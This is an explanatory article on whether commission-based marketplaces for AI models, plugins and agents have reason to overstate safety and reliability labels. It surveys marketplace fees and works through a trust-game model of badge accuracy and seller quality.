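# Do commissions inflate safety and reliability labels in marketplaces for AI models, plugins and agents?

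## What AI marketplaces charge and what their labels claim

An AI marketplace is a website, or a directory inside an app, where developers offer AI models, plugins, agent skills and agents to other people. Each item offered is called a listing. A model is the trained system itself, and a plugin connects a chatbot to an outside service. An agent is software that carries out work for its user with some independence, such as sorting email or filing invoices. An agent skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent follows to do a task. Some marketplaces keep a commission, which is a share of each sale, and most label their listings for safety or dependability. A marketplace that earns more when people buy more has a reason to make its sellers look good. Whether this concern applies to AI depends on who charges what and who issues which label. Whether the labels are inaccurate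 is a separate question from whether commissions made them so.

An invented listing, assembled from common parts, offers an agent that matches a small firm's invoices to its bank statements for $40 a month. It shows a rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars from 212 users, a security scan result of "no threats found", and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. Customers gave the stars, but the marketplace decided how to average them and which reviews to throw out. The marketplace also produced the scan result by running the agent's files through its own scanner or a contractor's. The certificate came from an auditing company that the developer chose and paid. It covers the developer's procedures, and the auditor may never have opened the agent. Of the parties behind these labels, only the marketplace takes a commission on the sale,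 which at 15 percent is $6 a month.

### Hidden quality on a two-sided platform

Economists call such a marketplace a two-sided platform. It serves buyers and sellers, and each group gains when the other grows. The owner can let buyers in free and take a commission from sellers, or charge neither side for the sale and earn from other things the traffic brings in, such as subscriptions or cloud computing. A marketplace earns *cV + o* from its listings, where *c* is the commission rate, *V* is the value of sales made through the marketplace, and *o* is all other income from the listings. The argument about commissions concerns *c*, but an owner that charges no commission can still have a strong financial reason to increase *o*.

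Buyers need labels because they know less than sellers, and they can lose out in two ways. One is moral hazard, where a seller delivers less than promised once the buyer has committed. The developer of the invoice agent might earn good reviews with an expensive model and then quietly switch to a cheaper one that makes more mistakes. The listing, the stars and the certificate would not change. An agent skill can also change after its scan.

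The other is adverse selection, where bad sellers come to dominate a market because buyers cannot tell them from good ones. George Akerlof explained the logic in 1970 with the example of used cars, and it applies easily to AI agents. Suppose a working invoice agent is worth $40 a month to a buyer, a faulty one is worth nothing, and half the agents on offer are faulty. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most $20. If a working agent costs its developer $25 a month in computing, that developer loses money at $20 and leaves. The faulty agents remain on sale because they cost next to nothing to run. Buyers eventually realise this and stop paying anything. An accurate label prevents this, since the developer of the working agent can then charge up to $40. But if every agent receives the label, buyers will again pay at most $20, and developers of working agents will leave.

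How much a label can do, and who can check it, depends on the kind of quality it describes. In 1970, Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that a buyer can inspect before purchase from experience attributes, which a buyer can judge only after use. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence attributes, which a buyer often cannot judge even after use. Their examples included repairs, where the customer gets back a working car but never learns whether it needed the new part. Whether the invoice agent matches invoices correctly is mostly an experience attribute, because a bookkeeper will notice most failures within weeks, though an error that surfaces only at the year-end audit is a harder case. Whether the agent also copies client records to a server abroad is a credence attribute, because a firm could use it for years and give it five stars without finding out. Reliability therefore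 tends to be an experience attribute and safety a credence attribute, but the boundary is blurred, since an agent that fails once in ten thousand tasks will look perfectly reliable to nearly every individual user.

Business buyers pay for their own checks. The research firm Forrester, in *Salesforce’s New AgentExchange Store*, uses the term "verification tax" for the time and money a company spends to prove that an AI tool is safe, accurate and compliant in its own setting. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, reviews the security of everything on its AgentExchange marketplace. Forrester judges that this review lowers the tax slightly but that buyers must still watch for falling accuracy, unintended behaviour and effects on the business. Smaller customers, and especially individuals, have no budget for such work, so they rely on the label.

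### Two meanings of "inflation"

People use the phrase "rating inflation" for two different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

For star ratings, inflation means that scores rise over time, or bunch near the top of the scale, while quality stays the same. A rise alone is weak evidence of inflation, because the average score should also go up if a marketplace removes its worst agents. To show inflation, a researcher needs a measure of quality that does not come from the scores. A rise can also be harmless. If every listing gained exactly 0.3 stars, the ranking would stay the same and an experienced buyer could subtract the increase. Bunching does more damage because the scale has a ceiling. Once nearly every agent scores between 4.7 and 5.0, a gap of a tenth of a star may reflect a few reviewers' moods as easily as a real difference in quality.

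A badge, meaning a yes-or-no label, inflates when bad listings receive it. Its accuracy can be described by two rates. The true-positive rate is the share of good listings that receive the badge, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad listings that receive it. (In computer security, "positive" often means the reverse, that a scanner raised an alarm.) Suppose 900 of 1,000 agent skills are sound and 100 are harmful. A "verified safe" badge with a true-positive rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent goes to 855 sound skills and 5 harmful ones, so about 0.6 percent of badged skills are harmful. If the false-positive rate rises to 50 percent, the badge goes to 50 harmful skills, and 5.5 percent of badged skills are harmful, over nine times the earlier share. But the share of all skills with a badge rises only from 86 percent to 90.5 percent, so someone who tracked the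 number of badges over time would barely notice that the badge had lost most of its usefulness.

The mix of sellers also affects how far buyers can trust a badge. Suppose the marketplace keeps the original, stricter badge, but more criminals hear about the marketplace and 300 of the 1,000 skills are now harmful. The badge then goes to 665 sound skills and 15 harmful ones, so 2.2 percent of badged skills are harmful. Adverse selection would have made the label less trustworthy to buyers, even though nobody had loosened the standard.

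### What the marketplaces charge

Critics of commissions usually have in mind Apple's and Google's app stores, which sell every kind of phone software, including AI apps. Apple's standard cut of in-app sales has long been 30 percent. PYMNTS's *Apple Launches Mini Apps Partner Program, Halves App Store Fees to 15%* reports that rate, along with a discount for small programs that run inside other apps. Apple's *App Store Small Business Program* charges 15 percent to developers with up to $1 million in yearly proceeds. Rates have started to differ by region. Since March 2026 the standard rate in mainland China has been 25 percent and the reduced one 12 percent, according to PPC Land's *Apple cuts App Store China fees* (2026). In the European Union, Apple (2026) moved on October 1 to 26 percent as standard and 15 percent for what it calls the vast majority of developers. Apple charges only 5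 percent, about a fifth of its standard EU rate, on apps that reach EU users entirely outside the App Store, but it still puts them through notarization, a review for basic functionality and serious threats.

Since June 30, 2026, Google Play has charged separate fees for its service and its billing system on sales to users in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area. Google's *Service fees* lists a service fee of 10 to 25 percent, depending on the type of sale and the date of the install, plus 5 percent if the user pays through Google's own billing. Older rates of 15 and 30 percent apply elsewhere until the new ones arrive, and Google's *A new era for choice and openness* schedules the last regions for September 2027. *Service fees* also reports that 97 percent of developers on Google Play pay no service fee, because their apps are free or make money in ways the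 fee doesn't cover. Broad claims about commissions should take this into account, since Google has no direct commission to protect on most of what it lists.

Salesforce is closer to the textbook case, since it sells AI agents as such in its marketplace and vouches for them. Salesforce's *How Is Revenue Shared in AgentExchange Checkout?* sets the commission at 15 percent, with no set-up or monthly fee. In its example, a developer who sells ten licences at $50 a month takes in $500 and pays $75 of that to Salesforce. Each card payment costs a further 30 cents, which goes to the payment company Stripe. Forrester counts more than 13,000 apps, agents and components in the marketplace, and notes that Salesforce pays partners from a $50 million fund to build more.

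The cloud companies charge far less. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, charges a 3 percent listing fee on software that runs as an online service. On privately negotiated contracts, the fee falls to 2 percent from $1 million and 1.5 percent from $10 million. Under Google Cloud's *Vendor Net Revenue Schedule*, vendors keep 97 to 98.5 percent, so the fee is 1.5 to 3 percent. Microsoft cut its fee to 3 percent from what it described as an industry standard of 20 percent. Nellis, reporting for Reuters on the launch of the combined Microsoft Marketplace, wrote that Microsoft would charge no commission, only a "publishing fee", and would make its money from the cloud services that sellers use. But *Cloud Marketplace* (Chizhik, July 2026), a comparison for resellers, still gives a flat 3 percent of the contract value, or 1.5 percent on qualifying renewals. The 3 percent figure is the better one to use,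 because a fee that rises with the value of the sale is a commission, whatever it is called.

Under its fee schedule, AWS charges a 20 percent fee for products that the customer runs on a server, including machine-learning models and containers (software packed together with everything it needs to run). The same developer could offer the same AI system as an online service and owe 3 percent. Both fees apply within one marketplace under one owner, so if commissions loosen labels, one would expect AWS to treat the 20 percent listings more leniently. The comparison would need care because the two groups of products differ in other ways too, but few marketplaces offer one as direct.

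AI developers mostly charge no commission in their own marketplaces. OpenAI's first attempt at a marketplace, the GPT Store of 2024, offered custom versions of ChatGPT made by users. OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store* promised to pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. The store is now being phased out. In August 2026, a user in OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), quoted a help article according to which personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date for GPTs in Enterprise workspaces and directs creators to plugins.

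The successor is much more ambitious. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) announced a directory of reviewed apps, whose developers could send users to their own websites to pay for physical goods. OpenAI takes no commission on those sales, according to a newsletter by Garreffa. In September 2026 the company added plugin extensions, which are full apps inside ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put their audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) describes the aim in its title. But 張 (2026), in *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式*, cites TechCrunch as observing that OpenAI has not yet announced a billing or revenue-sharing scheme. In *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue*, Owen (2026) draws on a CNBC report to describe ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature from November 2026 that lets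 OpenAI's agents shop with a user's card. OpenAI takes no cut of those purchases to start with, but it could introduce one later.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened catalogues where companies buy software through prepaid contracts. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes OpenAI's version as approved partner software that large customers can buy with part of the money they have already committed to OpenAI. Under Anthropic's *Claude Marketplace*, purchases from partners such as GitLab and Snowflake count against a customer's existing commitment, and Anthropic handles the invoices. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches marketplace for Claude-powered software* reports that Anthropic takes no commission.

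Among the open hubs, Hugging Face, the largest public collection of downloadable models, charges 0 percent, as does Anthropic's directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside services. AgentsBooks' guide *Agent Marketplace Economics* (2026) gives both figures. AgentsBooks runs a rival marketplace and has an interest in making its own 25 percent cut look normal, so it is unlikely to have understated its competitors' fees. ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the open-source agent OpenClaw, is free for both publishers and users. Three smaller businesses fall in between, and their terms change quickly. In 2025 Apify, a store for web-scraping and automation tools, kept 20 percent of developers' revenue. OpenRouter, which passes requests along to many companies' models, added about 5.5 percent when customers bought credit and no markup on the models themselves. Poe, Quora's chatbot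 app, sold subscriptions and paid the creators of its bots by the message or for bringing in subscribers.

| Marketplace | Date of terms | Commission | Other income from listings | Labels and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | March 2026 (China), October 2026 (EU) | 25% or 12% in China; 26% or 15% in the EU; 30% or 15% as the long-standing rates | Search advertising, developer memberships | Stars, age rating, privacy label |
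| Google Play | June 2026 (US, UK, EEA) | 10–25%, plus 5% for Google billing; 15% or 30% where old terms apply | Search advertising | Stars, content rating, data-safety form |
| Salesforce AgentExchange | Undated | 15% | Salesforce subscriptions | Security review, customer reviews |
| AWS Marketplace | January 2024 | 3% for online services; 20% for models and other server products; 1.5–3% for private contracts | Cloud use | Customer reviews |
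| Microsoft Marketplace | July 2026 | 3%; 1.5% on qualifying renewals | Cloud use | Security and compliance review, ratings |
| Google Cloud Marketplace | April 2025 | 1.5–3% | Cloud use | Entry rule against known vulnerabilities |
| OpenAI GPT Store | January 2024; closing December 2026 | None | ChatGPT subscriptions | Verified builder profile, human and automated review |
| ChatGPT apps and plugins | December 2025 to November 2026 | None announced | Subscriptions | Review before listing, notice of data shared |
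| OpenAI Marketplace | September 2026 | None announced | Prepaid company contracts | Approved partners |
| Claude Marketplace | At launch | None | Prepaid company contracts, partners' use of Claude | Selected partners |
| Anthropic connectors | May 2026 | None | Claude subscriptions | Directory listing |
| Hugging Face | May 2026 | None | Paid accounts, computing | File scans, likes, downloads, developers' model cards |
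| ClawHub | Early 2026 | None | None from sales | Scan results, stars, downloads |
| Apify | 2025 | 20% | Computing | Stars, share of runs that succeed |
| OpenRouter | 2025 | About 5.5% on credit | None of note | Uptime and speed by provider |
| Poe | 2025 | No simple rate; Poe pays creators | Subscriptions | Usage figures |

If a flattering label brings in an extra $100 of sales, AgentExchange earns $15. AWS earns $20 on a model that runs on a server and $3 on an online service. Anthropic, Hugging Face and ClawHub earn nothing, or nothing directly. Commissions could therefore drive label inflation where the rate is 15 or 20 percent, but the incentive is weak at 3 percent. Any badly inaccurate labels on a hub that charges no commission would need another explanation.

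The free hubs still have a financial interest in what they list. Google Cloud requires sellers to host their products primarily on its own cloud, so each sale can bring in monthly hosting revenue, quite possibly more than its 3 percent commission. In a report quoted by Channel Dive, Alastair Edwards of the research firm Omdia wrote that the cloud companies are competing hard to be the sales channel for agents because agents account for a growing share of cloud consumption. Matt Yanchyshyn, a vice-president at AWS, told Channel Dive that AWS had more than 2,700 agent listings, and CRN's *Microsoft Marketplace Promises Simpler AI Agent Purchasing Experience* reported over 3,000 AI products in Microsoft's catalogue. In the earlier sum, *c* is small and *o* may be large. *o* could also create an incentive to overstate quality, and cutting the commission would do little to weaken that incentive.

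When a customer spends $100 of its prepaid Anthropic commitment on a partner's product, it has $100 less to spend on Claude. If Anthropic passes the whole sum on, it gains only from the partner's own use of Claude and from offering a more flexible contract, which may appeal to the customer at the next signing. It might even lose money on a single sale. Cloud companies limit this effect by capping the credit, typically at between a fifth and a quarter of the total commitment, according to Chizhik. He also reports that most revenue on cloud marketplaces comes from private offers, with prices and terms negotiated by the buyer and seller, and rarely from the public listing. A badge on that listing may get a seller onto the shortlist, but in a large deal the buyer's own security team will usually review the product before anyone signs.

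### Who issues the labels

Labels on AI marketplaces come from users, the marketplace itself, certifiers paid by developers, and the developers themselves. The commission affects each of these issuers differently.

Users issue star ratings, reviews and likes. They earn nothing from a sale unless a seller has bribed them, and they know things about everyday performance that scanners cannot detect. They are less reliable on credence attributes, which are hard to judge even after use. AgentsBooks argues that evaluation and audit should count for more than reviews on agent marketplaces. The company has an interest in saying so because it has a marketplace to promote, but its reasoning holds at least for safety, since users cannot report a leak they never saw. The marketplace also influences ratings indirectly by choosing how to average them, when to ask for reviews, and whether to remove fake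 ones.

The marketplace issues scan results, "verified" badges and the approval that comes with admission. The commission directly affects its incentives here, since it also collects a share of each sale. Some of these labels are measurements, such as the uptime figures on OpenRouter or the share of successful runs on Apify, and anyone who uses the service enough can check them. Others, such as entry reviews, record a judgment. Forrester notes that every item on AgentExchange has passed the standard security review, so the review cannot help a buyer choose between two items there. Buyers never see the items Salesforce turned away, which makes the review's false-positive rate, the most useful figure to have, very hard to observe from outside. OpenAI's directory works the same way, except that apps which "resonate with users" may also get more prominent placement or a recommendation from ChatGPT.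 A recommendation in the middle of a conversation also works as a label, even though it carries no badge.

Certifiers such as the auditor in the opening example work on an issuer-pays basis, meaning that the party being examined pays the examiner. The auditor is tempted to be lenient because the client could take the next audit to a more forgiving competitor. Abolishing every commission in the table would not remove that temptation, because the auditor earns its fee whatever the marketplace charges.

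Developers label their own products more often than buyers probably realise. On Apple's and Google's stores, age ratings and privacy summaries start with a questionnaire that the developer fills in, and on Hugging Face the benchmark scores in a model card typically come from the developer. Developers keep 70 percent or more of each sale, so they have a much larger stake in it than the marketplace does, and they know the product best. The chance of being checked discourages them from answering dishonestly. Because the marketplace decides how thoroughly to check, its commission can also affect these labels by giving it a reason to check less.

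These categories of label can be hard to tell apart on the screen. A store prints the developer's answers in its own typeface, and ClawHub shows results from VirusTotal, an outside scanning service owned by Google, next to its users' stars. A buyer could reasonably assume that the marketplace vouches for all of it. When such a label is wrong, the cause may be a bribed reviewer, a weak scanner, a lenient auditor or a developer who ticked the wrong box, and only some of those failures are related to the marketplace's commission.

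## Why a marketplace paid by commission may overstate quality, and what limits it

A marketplace earns the same commission on a faulty agent as on a working one, so it can gain, at least for a while, by letting faulty agents carry a good label. If it does this too often, buyers stop trusting the label, good developers leave, and the marketplace loses its commissions. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin (2025) model these opposing forces mathematically in *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* and conclude that a marketplace has an incentive to inflate its labels up to a definite limit. The limit holds up well when checked, but the incentive depends on how the model treats undecided buyers, and under a more consistent treatment the marketplace has an incentive not to inflate.

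### The trust game

The model starts from a trust game, in which one player has to pay before finding out whether the other will keep a promise. A buyer visits the marketplace, meets one seller at random and decides whether to buy. If the buyer buys from a good seller, the product arrives and each gains *r*, a number between 0 and 1. If the seller is bad, nothing arrives, the seller gains 1 and the buyer loses 1. If the buyer walks away, both get 0. The seller also pays the marketplace a commission, *c*, on each sale. A bad seller keeps the buyer's money, so the 1 can naturally be read as the price and *c* as the commission rate.

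Suppose the price is $40 and *r* is 0.5. Before commission, a good seller makes $20 and the buyer gains $20, while a bad seller makes $40 and the buyer loses $40. A 15 percent commission leaves the good seller with $14 and the bad seller with $34. Cheating earns more on every completed sale, so good sellers can survive only by making more sales.

The marketplace can help them by giving a badge to a share α of good sellers (the true-positive rate) and a share β of bad ones (the false-positive rate). Buyers know both rates and the share of sellers that are good, and they buy whenever they expect to gain. Sellers tend to copy whichever type is earning more. The model uses the replicator equation from evolutionary biology for this, in which a type spreads at a rate equal to its earnings minus the average. Sellers may also quit and earn nothing, and good sellers will do so if *c* is larger than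 *r*.

With α at 0.9 and β at 0.2, a good seller has a badge 90 percent of the time and a bad seller 20 percent of the time. When more than 94.1 percent of sellers are good, buyers purchase from everyone, because most sellers without a badge are good ones that the marketplace failed to recognise. A bad seller then earns $34 per visit and a good seller $14, so cheating spreads. When between 30.8 and 94.1 percent of sellers are good, buyers purchase only from sellers with a badge. Good sellers then earn an average of $12.60 per visit and bad sellers $6.80, so more sellers become good. Below 30.8 percent, even a seller with a badge is too risky, so nobody buys.

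The share of good sellers therefore settles at 94.1 percent. The general formula is:

share of good sellers = (1 − β) / (*r*(1 − α) + (1 − β))

A higher α increases this share and a higher β reduces it. As long as the marketplace fails to recognise some good sellers, a few bad ones will remain, because if they all disappeared, buyers would stop looking at badges and the next seller to cheat would do very well.

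### The accuracy constraint

The market settles at that share only if good sellers earn more than bad ones while buyers are relying on the badge. A good seller's average earnings are then α(*r* − *c*) and a bad seller's are β(1 − *c*). The first must be larger, which puts a ceiling on the false-positive rate:

β < α(*r* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

This is the accuracy constraint. If the marketplace recognises every good seller (α = 1), the ceiling is what a good seller keeps from a sale divided by what a bad seller keeps. On the $40 product, with *r* still at 0.5, a 3 percent commission leaves the good seller $18.80 and the bad seller $38.80, so the ceiling is about 0.48. At 15 percent they keep $14 and $34, and the ceiling is about 0.41. At 30 percent they keep $8 and $28, and the ceiling is about 0.29.

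A higher commission requires more accurate labels because it takes a larger share of good sellers' profit. At the 30 percent rate, good and bad sellers both pay $12, which is 60 percent of a good seller's $20 profit but only 30 percent of a bad seller's $40. To keep good sellers in business, the marketplace has to offset this by giving them a bigger advantage in sales.

A marketplace that breaks the constraint eventually loses its sales, and with them its commissions. Suppose α is 0.9, the commission is 15 percent and β rises to 0.40, just above the ceiling of 0.37. While buyers rely on the badge, a good seller now earns $12.60 per visit and a bad seller $13.60. Cheating spreads until fewer than 47 percent of sellers are good, and then buyers stop trusting the badge and sales end. Neither type of seller now earns anything, so sellers have no reason to become good again. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin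 found the same collapse in a simulation of 10,000 sellers. The ceiling there was about 0.28, and the share of good sellers held steady when β was 0.20, but good sellers typically died out when it was 0.30.

The constraint gives buyers only weak protection. A marketplace at the 0.41 ceiling could give its badge to two in five bad sellers and stay in business. If 100 of its 1,000 skills were harmful, about 40 could carry a "verified safe" badge. The ceiling also depends heavily on *r*. At a 15 percent commission, it is 0.76 if good sellers keep 80 percent of the price as profit, but only 0.06 if they keep 20 percent. An agent that spends most of its subscription fee on computing therefore needs a far more accurate badge than one that costs little to run.

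### Free accuracy, costly accuracy and a commission the marketplace chooses

Within the ceiling, the marketplace can choose how accurate to be. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin begin with the case where accuracy costs nothing, and calculate that revenue rises both with how often good sellers get the badge (α) and with how often bad sellers do (β). Giving more badges to bad sellers increases their sales, but it also increases their number, which reduces revenue because they make fewer sales per visit than good sellers. In the paper's calculation, the extra sales outweigh that loss. Even so, the most profitable policy is to recognise every good seller. Bad sellers then almost disappear, so the marketplace earns the same at any β below the ceiling. Complete honesty, with β at zero, is therefore among its most profitable options.

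Real marketplaces have to pay for accuracy, so in the second case the marketplace gets only a certain level of it for free, such as it might reach by publishing honest averages of customer feedback. The paper's examples start with α at 0.6 and β at 0.4. The marketplace can make its badges less accurate for free by handing some out at random, but making them more accurate costs money, and the cost grows without limit as they approach perfection. Over a wide range of conditions, the most profitable α and β are both higher than at the start. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin interpret this as a marketplace paying to make good and bad sellers harder to tell apart.

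That interpretation is too strong. Under the paper's own cost function, blurring is free, so a marketplace that spends money must be buying new information. It uses the information to give badges to more good sellers, but in the process it also gives them to more bad ones. The badge is lenient, but the marketplace has not paid to make it useless. Surprisingly, the most profitable β tends to rise when accuracy becomes cheaper, because the marketplace can then afford to move further from its starting point. It also tends to rise with *r*, since a larger profit for good sellers raises the ceiling. When *r* is low and accuracy is expensive, the marketplace invests nothing and makes no sales.

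In the third case the marketplace also sets its own commission, usually at more than 80 percent of a good seller's profit, which would be over 40 percent of the price when *r* is 0.5. At exactly 40 percent, the ceiling on β is 0.17 even if the marketplace recognises every good seller. The marketplace now pays to move β below its starting value under a wide range of conditions, and buyers benefit from the more accurate badge. Sellers do badly because the commission takes most of what they earn. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin note that competition from other marketplaces and sales channels may keep the commission lower. The highest standard rate on the AI marketplaces described earlier is 30 percent, and most charge much less. The paper's main illustrations use higher values of *c*, 0.45 and 0.72, so their exact results may not apply here.

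### How much a marketplace could gain

The gain is tiny for more typical numbers. With *r* at 0.5, α at 0.9 and a 15 percent commission, raising β from 0.20 to 0.35 lifts sales per visit from 0.929 to 0.930. For the $40 product, that is about 95 more sales per 100,000 visits, or about $570 in commission. Good sellers make about 1,200 fewer sales and bad sellers about 1,300 more. A β of 0.35 is also close to the ceiling of 0.37, and few marketplaces know their false-positive rate that precisely, so the marketplace would be risking all its income for very little.

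The gain is larger when the badge is worse at recognising good sellers. With α at 0.6, raising β from zero to 0.20 lifts sales per visit from 0.750 to 0.760, adding about $6,000 in commission per 100,000 visits. The numerator of the paper's formula for the gain contains (1 − α)², so the gain shrinks quickly as recognition improves.

### Undecided buyers

All of these gains depend on how the model breaks a tie. Once the share of good sellers settles, a buyer who meets a seller without a badge expects neither to gain nor to lose by purchasing. In the model, such buyers purchase with probability one half. Sales rise with β because of this assumption.

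With α at 0.9 and β at 0.20, the coin toss means a good seller makes a sale on 95 percent of visits and a bad seller on 60 percent. Good sellers earn $13.30 on average, and bad sellers earn $20.40. Sellers copy whoever earns more, so the number of bad sellers should grow, and the market can't be in equilibrium.

What holds the market in place is that buyers keep changing their behaviour. If the share of good sellers slips just below 94.1 percent, buyers refuse everyone without a badge, and good sellers recover. If it climbs just above, buyers accept everyone, and bad sellers gain ground. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin allow for this by using Filippov's method, a standard way of solving equations that jump at a threshold. But the same method also determines how often buyers must accept sellers without a badge, and in general the answer isn't half the time. It is the probability *q* at which good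 and bad sellers earn the same:

*q* = *A* / (*A* + 1 − *r*), where *A* = α(*r* − *c*) − β(1 − *c*)

Here *A* is the earnings advantage good sellers have while buyers rely on the badge. A less accurate badge shrinks this advantage, so good sellers need buyers to rely on the badge more of the time. In the example, *q* is 0.225 when β is 0.20, and only 0.034 when β is 0.35. Buyers become much more wary of sellers without a badge, and the marketplace loses sales. The table compares the two rules, with *r* at 0.5 and a 15 percent commission.

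| α | β | Share of good sellers | Sales per visit, coin toss | Sales per visit, equal earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.891 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.929 | 0.930 | 0.865 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.648 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.800 | 0.760 | 0.556 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its equations. Once the two types of seller earn the same, raising β from 0.20 to 0.35 loses the marketplace about 2,500 sales per 100,000 visits, worth $15,000 in commission, instead of gaining it 95 sales.

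The reversal does not depend on the numbers chosen. Let *k* be (1 − α)/(1 − β), which is the chance that a good seller lacks the badge divided by the chance that a bad seller lacks it. Some algebra then gives:

sales per visit = 1 − (1 − *r*²)*k* / [(1 + *rk*)(1 − *c* − *k*(*r* − *c*))]

Sales fall as *k* rises, and *k* rises with β whenever α is below 1. When α is 1, *k* is zero and β has no effect, as in the original. The average buyer's gain per visit, *r*(1 − *k*)/(1 + *rk*), also falls as *k* rises. At a given commission, the same badge is therefore best for both the marketplace and its buyers, and the paper's central conflict of interest disappears.

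Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin nearly make this point in their supplement, where they note that in a market with a finite number of sellers, revenue depends on how much time the market spends on each side of the threshold, so the marketplace's incentives may differ from those in the main model. They treat this as a complication of small markets, but the equations suggest that it matters in large ones too. This check applies to the November 2025 preprint. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin still conclude in the abstract of the later *PNAS* version that the platform has an incentive to inflate ratings.

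In this version of the model, the accuracy constraint still holds, because it depends only on what sellers earn while buyers rely on the badge. The link between high commissions and accuracy gets stronger, so a large commission gives the marketplace a good reason to keep bad sellers from getting the badge. If β rises from 0.20 to 0.25 while α stays at 0.9, a marketplace with a 3 percent commission loses about $780 over 100,000 visits, and one with a 30 percent commission loses about $10,200.

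A marketplace paid by commission can still prefer a lenient badge. A security scanner usually has a sensitivity setting, and a setting that clears more good agents will also clear more bad ones. Suppose a strict setting gives the badge to 80 percent of good sellers and 10 percent of bad ones, and a lenient setting gives it to 95 percent and 30 percent. At a 15 percent commission, sales per visit are 0.81 under the strict setting and 0.94 under the lenient one. Buyers also gain more on average, $17.90 per visit instead of $14, so they would choose the lenient setting too. A researcher who saw β, the share of bad sellers who get the badge, triple might still accuse the marketplace of inflating its badge to earn commissions.

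The marketplace might also inflate the badge because buyers take time to notice. If β rises from 0.20 to 0.35 without anyone outside the company knowing, more bad sellers carry a badge that buyers still trust. Sales rise by about 680 per 100,000 visits until buyers and sellers adjust, then settle about 2,500 below where they started. A manager with a quarterly target might still choose the short-term gain. *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms* reports that purchases rose after a platform changed its display rule in a way that inflated ratings, which is consistent with such a gain. The temptation is strongest when buyers take years to find out, as they may with a safety label.

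### What the model leaves out

The model has a single marketplace, so buyers who distrust its badge can only choose not to buy. Real buyers can switch to a competitor long before β reaches the ceiling. Competition should therefore tighten the constraint where buyers can compare badges, but it could also loosen it if sellers move to whichever marketplace approves them most easily.

In the model, the marketplace assigns badges afresh in each period, and a buyer never returns to the same seller. But most AI agents are sold by subscription, so a customer who notices that the invoice agent is making mistakes will cancel after a month or two, and the developer loses the remaining payments. The developer also risks losing good ratings built up over years. But a good record also protects a developer who lets quality slip, because new customers will take a while to notice. Chiba-Okabe and Plotkin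 list repeat purchases, accumulated ratings and sellers who manipulate their own ratings among the things their model leaves out.

In the model, a bad purchase costs the buyer exactly the price, but an agent that leaks a firm's client records could easily cost the firm a hundred times the subscription fee. A larger loss doesn't change the ceiling, which depends only on what sellers earn, but it does make buyers more careful. When α is 0.9 and β is 0.20, increasing the buyer's loss from a bad agent from $40 to $400 raises the resting share of good sellers from 94.1 to 99.4 percent. But buyers react this way only if they know how large the loss would be and how accurate the badge is. They also have less reason to be careful when the loss falls on someone else, such as the clients whose records leaked.

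By contrast, the ceiling on β depends heavily on how much a bad seller gains. In the model, a bad seller gains only the price, which fits a developer selling a shoddy product. But a criminal whose agent steals passwords may care little about the $40 price. If the stolen data is worth another $160, the bad seller keeps $194 after a 15 percent commission, while the good seller still keeps $14. The ceiling on β then falls from 0.41 to 0.07, even if the marketplace recognises every good seller. A badge that limits shoddy agents may therefore not be nearly accurate enough to keep out malware.

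Finally, the commission is the marketplace's only income in the model. A hub that charges no commission but earns from cloud computing would have the loosest ceiling, 0.50 when *r* is 0.5 and α is 1, because it takes nothing from the good seller's margin. The ceiling is lower if sellers have to pay for the computing. The hub's incentives would depend on how much computing good and bad listings use, which the model does not cover.

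### Other models of what a platform reveals

Other economists have asked how much a platform should tell buyers about its sellers, usually without assuming that sellers imitate each other. In *Quality Selection in Two-Sided Markets*, Light, Johari and Weintraub (2019) study a platform that knows its sellers' quality and wants to maximise revenue. They find that, under some conditions, the platform does best by banning some sellers and not distinguishing between the rest. Salesforce's entry review for AgentExchange works in much the same way. A marketplace may therefore have a financial reason to publish only a pass mark and withhold the detailed results, even if every pass is deserved.

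In *Recommendations with Costly Verification* (Gao and Ma, 2026), the main limit on the platform is that buyers can check its recommendations themselves. The platform earns more from a risky product than from a safe one, perhaps because its share of the revenue is higher. Suppose that 10 percent of the agents it recommends would lose the buyer $40. Checking then saves a buyer $4 on average, so buyers who can check for less than $4 do so, and the rest trust the recommendation. Buyers who check buy only the good agents, so the platform can sell bad ones only to buyers who don't check. If it recommends more bad agents, it sells more of them to trusting buyers, but some of those buyers will start to check.

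Gao and Ma show that when checking becomes easier for buyers, false recommendations never increase if the platform decides case by case. They can increase if the platform commits to a policy in advance, particularly when some buyers are sophisticated and others naive. Buyers who almost trusted the platform before will now check regardless, so the platform can no longer win them over by being more honest. Most of the buyers who still accept its word would hardly ever check, so the platform loses little by misleading them. AI marketplaces serve a similar mix of buyers, so a free tool for testing agents could help companies with security teams and leave individuals with worse recommendations than before.

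The size of the commission may also affect what a platform recommends. Marstaller (2026), in *Recommendation Design, Pricing, and Regulation*, models a platform that sets its commission and ranks products by price and by how well they suit the buyer. If a regulator caps the commission rate, the platform may give less weight to low prices in its rankings, which reduces buyers' gains from the cap. This result concerns rankings and prices, so it is weak evidence about safety labels, but it does show that a platform may redesign its recommendations when it loses commission income.

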